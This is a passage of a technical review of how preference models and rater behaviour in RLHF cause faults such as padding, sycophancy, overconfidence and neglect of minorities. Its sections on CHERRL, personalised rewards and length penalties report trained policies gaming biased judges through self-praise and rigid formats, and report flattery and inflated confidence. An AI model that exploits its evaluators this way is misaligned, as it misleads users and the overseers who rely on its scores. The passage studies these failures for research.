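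Mixing 13 raters also adds hidden context, since the reward model doesn't know which rater made each choice. Over-optimisation was strongest with both the mixture and the reversed labels, but it also seemed to occur with reversed labels alone, so hidden context probably wasn't necessary. The evidence that a consistent rater prevents over-optimisation is weaker, because GPT-4 both labelled the comparisons and evaluated the results. A policy that learned to exploit GPT-4's preferences would have appeared to keep improving.

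The simulation ranked training methods much as people did. Across eleven models, the rankings from simulated and human feedback had a correlation of 0.98. The eleven included some that the researchers evaluated but didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B. These differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly, and without them the correlation was 0.94.

Training a policy in the simulation didn't make people prefer its answers more often. PPO raised the policy's win rate with simulated annotators from 37% to 47%, but its win rate with people went from 44% to 43%. When PPO was trained on human choices instead, the win rate with people reached 55%. The simulation could therefore predict which method would work best on human data without producing a policy that people liked.

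### Planting a bias in the judge

Random errors can't show how a policy comes to prefer one particular feature. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with CHERRL, a training environment with two judges. One language model scores each answer against a list of criteria. A second one checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature:

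reward = quality score + 0.5 · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on this reward. They tested four features on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). The features were particular words, a tone that includes kind wishes, self-praise, and a rigid format, such as a fixed three-part structure. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In most of those six, the reward kept rising while the quality score fell or stopped improving.

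The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 training steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a lower value means the feature was rarer in successful answers. The last column shows results on a separate test of the trained skill.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploited from step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
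| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | Not exploited | – |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | Not exploited | – |

Training without a bonus gave scores of 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on the VerInstruct test, so each policy that exploited a bonus ended up less skilled than it would have been without one. On the VerInstruct test, all three policies also scored below the model they started from, which scored 31.7.

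Within each dataset, the model was quicker to learn features that were associated with good answers. Bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforced these features along with the behaviour that made the answers good. This explanation is plausible, although it rests on only three features per dataset.

The policy also exploited some features faster than others once it had discovered them. The format feature spread slowly, perhaps because it was hard to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

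The researchers think that the other two features went unexploited because they were rare in those settings, and that longer training might have changed this. Rarity matters here as it does for sycophancy. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 would raise a feature's share of equally good answers from 1% to 60%, but from 0.0001% to only 0.015%. The same bias in a judge can therefore do little harm with one policy and a lot with another.

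CHERRL trains the policy directly on the judges' scores and fits no preference model, so optimising against a biased judge is enough to produce reward hacking, even without the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment does fit a preference model. They planted a bias in under 1% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learned it.

### Raters who disagree or reason badly

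Hidden context can also mislead optimisation without any bias towards a surface feature. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' coin-toss simulation, the alternative numbered 1 has the highest average value, but its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as for the alternative numbered 0.45. A policy that maximised the fitted score would select an alternative just below 0.8, where the coin toss starts to affect the value, and lose a fifth of the achievable value. The researchers fitted only the scores, so this loss is a prediction from their result and was not observed.

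*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a case where the damage depends heavily on how hard a developer optimises. In it, 70% of people value an option 1 point above the alternative, and the other 30% value it M points below. With M = 10, the option is worse by 2.3 points on average. But if each person follows Bradley-Terry, the option still wins 51.2% of comparisons, because the 30% can at most reject it every time, however much they dislike it. A single Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons would therefore score the option 0.047 points higher than the alternative. Starting from equal probabilities, the optimal policy would choose it 1.6 times as often as the alternative at β = 0.1, and 110 times as often under the harder optimisation of β = 0.01.

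Choices alone don't show how strongly the 30% feel, but simulated raters can also produce data such as the time each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary. If we ignore response times, the model gives Bradley-Terry choice probabilities. It also predicts faster choices when preferences are strong. In the example above, the 30% would decide more than four times as fast as the rest.

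Simulated raters can also make systematic mistakes in reasoning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) turns multiple-choice questions about biases such as the gambler's fallacy into pairs of answers, one correct and one that fits the bias, so the answer key shows which labels are wrong. It uses two sources, one with 205 questions and the other with 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases.

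Systematic mistakes can do more harm than a larger number of random ones. Suppose a rater commits the sunk-cost fallacy on the 10% of questions that invite it and answers everything else correctly. A well-fitted reward model will favour answers that commit the fallacy, even though 90% of the labels are right. If instead 25% of otherwise correct labels are reversed at random, a reward model trained on enough comparisons will still rank every pair correctly. The overall accuracy of the labels is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from them.

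### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could find out when the preference model causes failures by testing every combination of four kinds of simulated rater, several preference models and several strengths of optimisation. Let q be the true value of an answer and f the amount of some surface feature, such as length.

- **Exact Bradley-Terry raters** choose A over B with probability σ(q(A) − q(B)).
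- **Mixed groups** follow the same formula, but each group has its own q, and the data don't record who belongs to which group.
- **Cyclic raters** decide each pair by whichever quality differs most between the two answers, such as accuracy, clarity or warmth.
- **Biased but consistent raters** choose A with probability σ(q(A) − q(B) + c · (f(A) − f(B))), where c is the size of the bias.

The biased raters also follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with q + c · f in place of q. A more flexible preference model would therefore learn the same bias.

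For each kind of rater, the researchers would fit three models to both a small and a large set of comparisons: an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a general pairwise model, and a Bradley-Terry model that also receives the rater's group. That makes 24 fitted models. Best-of-N can vary the strength of optimisation with little compute, because it leaves the policy unchanged and each fitted model can be reused for every N. The researchers would also need some PPO runs, because PPO can find answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

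A fault that shrinks with more comparisons comes from estimation error. A fault that disappears when the model is given the rater's group comes from omitted context. If a fault remains after both changes and after switching to a general pairwise model, and it grows with optimisation, the labels are the likely cause. The table lists the predictions for each fault, except those for cyclic raters.

| Fault | Exact Bradley-Terry raters | Mixed groups | Biased but consistent raters |
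|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Only with few comparisons, if better answers tend to be longer | If one long answer partly suits several groups | With any amount of data |
| Heavy formatting | Only with few comparisons, if better answers tend to have more of it | If most raters, but not all readers, see it displayed properly | With any amount of data |
| Sycophancy | Only with few comparisons, if users in the data are usually right | If enough raters share the user's false belief | With any amount of data |
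| Overconfidence | Only with few comparisons, if confident answers are usually right | If most raters can't check the facts | With any amount of data |
| Neglect of minorities | No, because nobody disagrees | With any amount of data, and worse with strong optimisation | Only if the bias works against the minority |

Raters with cyclic preferences are the clearest test of the Bradley-Terry formula, but they have no built-in preference for any of these features. A cycle could increase or reduce a fault, and in the four-answer example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* it makes the reward less favourable to agreement.

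The experiment could detect the effect of an uneven preference cycle. Suppose again that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, and that A is the longest answer. The Bradley-Terry fit scores A 0.42 points above C and 0.84 above B. If the reference policy writes all three equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes A 98% of the time, although raters prefer C to A.

Switching to a general pairwise model won't change this if the policy still maximises its average chance of beating the reference policy's answers, because that average is the Borda count and A has the highest. A policy trained with Nash learning would write C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, so the share of A, the longest answer, would fall from 98% to 17%. The researchers therefore need to vary both the preference model and the rule for choosing answers, or they could wrongly conclude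 that the preference model doesn't matter.

Several studies have already run parts of this design:

| Raters | Preference model | Optimisation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no errors | Bradley-Terry | Best-of-N and PPO, many strengths | Gao and colleagues |
| One score, with and without Bradley-Terry errors | Bradley-Terry | Best-of-N and a reweighted policy, many strengths | Aouad and colleagues |
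| 13 simulated raters with reversed labels | Bradley-Terry | Best-of-N, PPO and others, several strengths | Dubois and colleagues |
| Hidden coin toss | Bradley-Terry | None | Siththaranjan and colleagues |
| Three groups with different tastes | Bradley-Terry, for everyone or for each cluster | None | Gopinadh and colleagues |
| Groups and cycles over three colours | Bradley-Terry | PPO | Maura-Rivero and colleagues |
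| Biased towards formatting | Bradley-Terry | Best-of-N, DPO and PPO | Zhang and colleagues |
| Biased judge | None | Reinforcement learning | Wang and colleagues |

The row for exact raters is the best covered, and its experiments confirm that optimisation can do harm even when the preference model has no defect. No listed experiment varies the raters, the preference model and the strength of optimisation together on ordinary chatbot questions. The evidence in the mixed and cyclic rows, where the formula or the missing context should matter most, comes mainly from small artificial tasks.

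### How far simulated results carry over

A simulated rater is a trained model and may share biases with the policy it trains. Dubois and colleagues found that their raters favoured answers from the same model as the rater and answers that came first. They controlled for both biases but warn that there may be others they didn't notice. In CHERRL, the policy and both judges belong to the Qwen family, and the quality judge is unbiased only in the sense that nobody planted a bias in it. If it also favours a feature that the policy overuses, the quality score won't reveal the overuse.

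The same problem can affect later evaluation. Some of the policies that exploited a bonus in CHERRL scored no worse on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a language model. The researchers suspect that this judge also gave higher scores for the same tricks.

A gold model can also have errors that a policy can exploit. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used the reward model PairRM as their gold rater and GPT-4 as a second judge. They would count a policy as hacked if PairRM rated it higher after training and GPT-4 rated it lower. They point out that even then PairRM's ratings would be correct by the experiment's definition. Zhang, Huo and colleagues showed that a leading reward model can give high scores to gibberish. If a gold model did this, the gibberish would count as a success in the simulation, and a second judge would help only if it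 didn't make the same mistake.

Simulations are more reliable for comparing methods than for deciding how strongly to apply them. Dubois and colleagues found that the KL weights that worked in simulation differed from those that worked with human feedback, partly because the learned rewards had a different scale. A developer therefore can't use the point at which a simulated policy starts to get worse to decide when to stop training on human choices. Their comparison of simulated and human feedback covers only simple, single-turn requests and one starting model.

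The hardest thing to establish from these experiments is whether a planted cause also operates in real models. CHERRL shows that a bonus for self-praise can make a model praise itself, but not that human raters give such a bonus, or one as large as the researchers chose. A real model might instead learn to praise itself from its pretraining text or from a poorly fitted reward.

Researchers could narrow this gap by giving simulated raters biases as large as those measured in people. In the WebGPT data, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, and PPO then increased the average length from 100 to 230 tokens. Researchers could give simulated raters the same preference for length, make length unrelated to quality, and keep the models and training settings the same. If the answers grew to only 150 tokens, the bias in the labels would not explain the other 80 tokens of growth.

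## What changes when the preference model or the reward is replaced or corrected

If the Bradley-Terry model causes a fault, a better preference model trained on the same labels should reduce it. Researchers have built several replacements, but few have used them to train policies. Others keep the Bradley-Terry model and correct its scores, usually to remove a bias towards one surface feature. Corrections are weaker evidence about causes because they can suppress a fault whatever its cause.

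### General pairwise models

The simplest general pairwise model reads both answers together, but comparing K answers then takes about K² readings, and the prediction can change when the answers swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids both problems by reading each answer separately and giving it several numbers. In the smallest version, each answer gets two numbers, u and v, and

log-odds that A beats B = u(A) · v(B) − v(A) · u(B)

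If v is 1 for every answer, this becomes u(A) − u(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model. If v varies, the model can represent cyclic preferences. For example, three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.89 each beat the next two-thirds of the time. Larger versions sum several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt.

The researchers tested this on four sets of cyclic comparisons they built from UltraFeedback. In one set, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. The general model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50–63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry models could not have exceeded 67%. Because the researchers constructed the cycles, the test shows what the model can represent but not how often raters' choices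 are cyclic.

The general model also did better on RewardBench than the older Bradley-Terry models after training on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons. With the best number of dimensions for each network, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for Gemma 2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Each RewardBench item has one preferred and one rejected answer, which a single score can always rank correctly. The gain must therefore come from how well the networks learned, not from removing a limit of the Bradley-Terry formula.

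### Nash learning

A general pairwise model supplies no score for the policy to maximise, so training needs a different goal. Nash learning treats training as a game between two players who each choose a policy. As Calandriello and colleagues describe it, each player's payoff is

P(own answer beats the other's) − β · KL(own policy ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(other policy ‖ π_ref)

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. To approach it, the algorithm draws an answer y from the current policy and a rival y′ from a blend of the current and reference policies. It then changes the probability of y in proportion to

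P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

An answer therefore becomes more likely only if it wins often enough to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that when both answers come from the current policy, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π) / β) / Z

Here P(y beats π) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the policy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

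This formula shows why comparing Nash learning with ordinary RLHF at the same β is a misleading test of the preference model. Suppose again that every rater picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time and the reference policy writes both equally often. The longer answer's chance of beating the policy's answer is always 0.2 higher than the shorter one's, whatever the policy. At β = 0.1, Nash learning writes the longer answer 88% of the time, compared with 99.98% for ordinary RLHF. Bradley-Terry already describes these raters exactly, so the difference comes from weaker optimisation. Nash learning optimises win probabilities, which vary less than log-odds, so the same β restrains it more. At β = 0.024, it also writes the longer answer 99.98% of the time.

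### Policies trained with both kinds of model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained policies with both kinds of preference model. It used self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) and its own general preference optimisation (GPO), two methods in which the policy competes against its own earlier answers. All the policies started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and were trained for three rounds. The table shows how much the average answer lengthened and how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's answers to its own, adjusted for length.

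| Preference model's size and training method | Change in length, Bradley-Terry | Change in length, general pairwise | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, general pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | +9% | +28% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, GPO | +10% | +32% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | −1% | +22% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | +1% | +66% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The general pairwise model led to longer answers than the Bradley-Terry model in every round of all four settings. Without adjustment for length, its policies had win rates one to four points higher, which the paper counts as an improvement. After the adjustment, their win rates were lower in every comparison, so the extra wins probably came from the extra length.

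This is the most direct evidence on whether the Bradley-Terry formula causes padding, and it suggests that it doesn't. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models' scores may differ in scale, which would make optimisation stronger for one policy than the other. But stronger optimisation alone doesn't seem to explain the results for the 2B models. With GPO, the general model's policy wrote responses 7% longer than the starting model's after one round and had an adjusted win rate of 35.3%. The Bradley-Terry policy's responses were 5% longer after two rounds, with a win rate of 38.9%.

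The paper's main results do not measure formatting, sycophancy or stated confidence. The only evidence on formatting is Zhang and colleagues' test of judges, in which a different general pairwise model chose bold text and lists at least as consistently as a Bradley-Terry model did. Calandriello and colleagues compared their methods on summarisation, where a model has few opportunities to flatter a user or state its confidence.

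### A spread of scores instead of one

Distributional preference learning is a response to hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who propose it, have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. One version gives an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents how much an answer's value varies between contexts, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

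The spread in an answer's scores can reveal that context is missing. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between answers' average scores rather than the spread within each answer. For the first version, the share was 0.89 after training on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both combined. The drop showed that something was missing from the combined data, even though the model never saw which instruction a rater had followed.

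The researchers then repeated their test on 187 pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks. They scored each response first by its average and then by the bottom 1% of its range, a cautious rule that penalises responses with a wide spread.

| Reward model trained on both sets of labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation, scored by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
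| Average and standard deviation, scored by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several score levels, scored by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several score levels, scored by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Changing the preference model alone didn't help. Both new models preferred the harmful response slightly more often than the ordinary model did, by 10 and 13 pairs out of 187. The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, which needs the spread of a response's scores as well as their average. For example, a harmful answer might have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because raters judging helpfulness like it and raters judging harmlessness don't, while a refusal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer wins on average, but the refusal wins under the cautious rule because its bottom 1% of scores falls below −1.2, compared with −3.7 for the harmful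 answer.

The same caution could harm minorities. The version with a standard deviation lowers an answer's score by the same amount whether the spread comes from people who love the answer or people who hate it. Information about student grants, which matters greatly to a few students and not at all to the rest, could therefore lose points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy, and they tested jailbreaks and helpfulness rather than length, formatting, sycophancy or confidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a similar method, in which a language model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the two models differ in more than the formula, and the Bradley-Terry model was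 the most accurate model on PPE-P, the benchmark that tests agreement with human preferences. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show whether a policy trained on the new scores would produce less padding or flattery.

### Personalised and group-specific rewards

A personalised reward takes the user as an input, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, user). Developers can supply the user's group if it is known, cluster raters by their past choices, or fit a mixture of rater types. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO that fits such a mixture by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each rater's type and refitting each type's preferences.

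The evidence for personalised rewards concerns one fault, the neglect of minorities. Both the separate reward models of Gopinadh and colleagues and the group-specific policy of Brodkey and colleagues served groups better than a single model or policy did. Neither experiment could show an effect on the other four faults, because the first included no policy training and the second used ratings of coffee.

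Personalising the reward can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If each rater picks the longer answer 70% of the time, each rater's own reward will score the longer answer 0.847 points higher, just as the pooled reward does.

Personalising the reward could make sycophancy worse. Suppose half the raters share the user's false belief, so that a pooled reward puts the agreeing answer only 0.20 points ahead. A reward that takes the user's belief into account puts it 2.20 points ahead for users who hold that belief. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the trained policy at β = 1 agrees with these users 90% of the time, compared with 55% under the pooled reward. The personalised reward models people's choices more accurately, but it does more harm because these users prefer answers that agree with their false belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of user profiles suggest that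 this risk is real.

### What single comparisons can't reveal

When nobody has recorded the raters' types, developers have to infer them from the choices. Raheja and Pochhi restate a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of types in a population requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons.

For example, suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair of answers splits both populations evenly, so anonymous comparisons look the same in each, no matter how many are collected. But the best compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, because those are everyone's second choices. Asking each rater to rank all three answers would show the difference.

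Two linked comparisons from each rater would also be enough to distinguish the two populations here, consistent with Halpern and colleagues' result. In the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C, while in the second they prefer C to B. Developers need several judgements that they can trace to the same person.

OpenAI collected rankings of this kind for InstructGPT, but it split each ranking into pairs and fit a single reward to all of them. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, wouldn't recover the types by itself either, because it still gives each answer one score. To recover them, developers would have to fit a mixture of such models.

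A single split is also ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers raters who have no preference between two answers but must pick one anyway. If 60% of raters choose A, that could mean that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% toss a coin. The paper argues that anonymous binary choices can't distinguish these cases, so a better estimator wouldn't help.

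The paper also considers asking the same raters the question again, which would provide new evidence. If nobody remembered their earlier answer, no one would switch answers in the first case, while 40% would in the second. A "no preference" button might reveal the same difference with less effort.

These limits also apply to distributional preference learning. The spread of scores it estimates fits the comparisons, but other mixtures of raters may fit them equally well.

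### A length penalty that changed something else

Many developers leave the preference model alone and correct one known bias in the score. Lamparth and colleagues tested what else such a correction changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a penalty for length:

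corrected reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, the penalty for an extra 100 tokens was 8 points. The table compares the results with no penalty (λ = 0) and with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
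| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answering in its own words | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. But the model became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less well whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and a test of whether the model gave in to users showed no significant change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the correction.

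Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which optimisation shifts from the penalised feature to another that the reward model also rewards. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score the more confident wording that remains higher.

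The result may have a simpler explanation. Hedges and intermediate reasoning both take up tokens, so the penalty might have removed them directly, even with a reward model whose scores did not depend on confidence. Repeating the experiment with such a model would show which explanation is right.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement, although this effect did not appear in the training experiment.

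### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

To prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, Lamparth and colleagues use features that follow bell curves and a reward that is a weighted sum of those features. In that setting, removing w points of reward per unit of length changes the trained policy's average value of any other feature f by

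change in f = − w · Cov(f, length) / β

The covariance is over the reference policy's answers. If that policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance between confidence and length is negative, so removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more confident. The old reward for length had been holding confidence down. The same formula applies to true quality, which gives four possible outcomes:

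| In the reference policy's answers | Confidence is unrelated to length | Shorter answers are more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers tend to be worse | Quality rises, with no side effect | Quality rises, but so does confidence |
| Longer answers tend to be better | Quality falls | Quality falls and confidence rises |

A fixed test set contains the same answers in all four cases, so every score calculated from it is the same, even for a tester who knows each answer's true quality. To tell the outcomes apart, testers have to measure the quality and other features of the policy's answers before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two reference policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, a bias could move to a feature that nobody measured.

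A published correction can pass one check and fail another. Huang and colleagues' method fits a curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between the two across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N chooses between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before.

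Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on corrections. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve evaluated the policy's outputs and reported better quality, but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the trained policy's quality. None measured the policy's confidence.

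### When the right and wrong remedies look alike

A fault can disappear even when the remedy does not address its cause. In the earlier example, raters usually want long study notes but short answers for reading aloud. Without information about the purpose, the policy at β = 0.1 writes the long answer 98.3% of the time for both uses.

A developer who attributes the long answer's lead to a bias towards length might subtract 0.405 points from its reward. This cancels the lead, so the policy writes the long answer half the time. A developer who identifies the real cause would instead include the purpose in the input to both the reward model and the policy. The policy then writes the long answer almost every time for study notes and almost never for reading aloud, which is also half the time overall if the two purposes are equally common.

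The penalty and the added context reduce average length by the same amount. Only results broken down by purpose would show that the penalty left the policy choosing lengths at random, while the added context gave most people the length they wanted.
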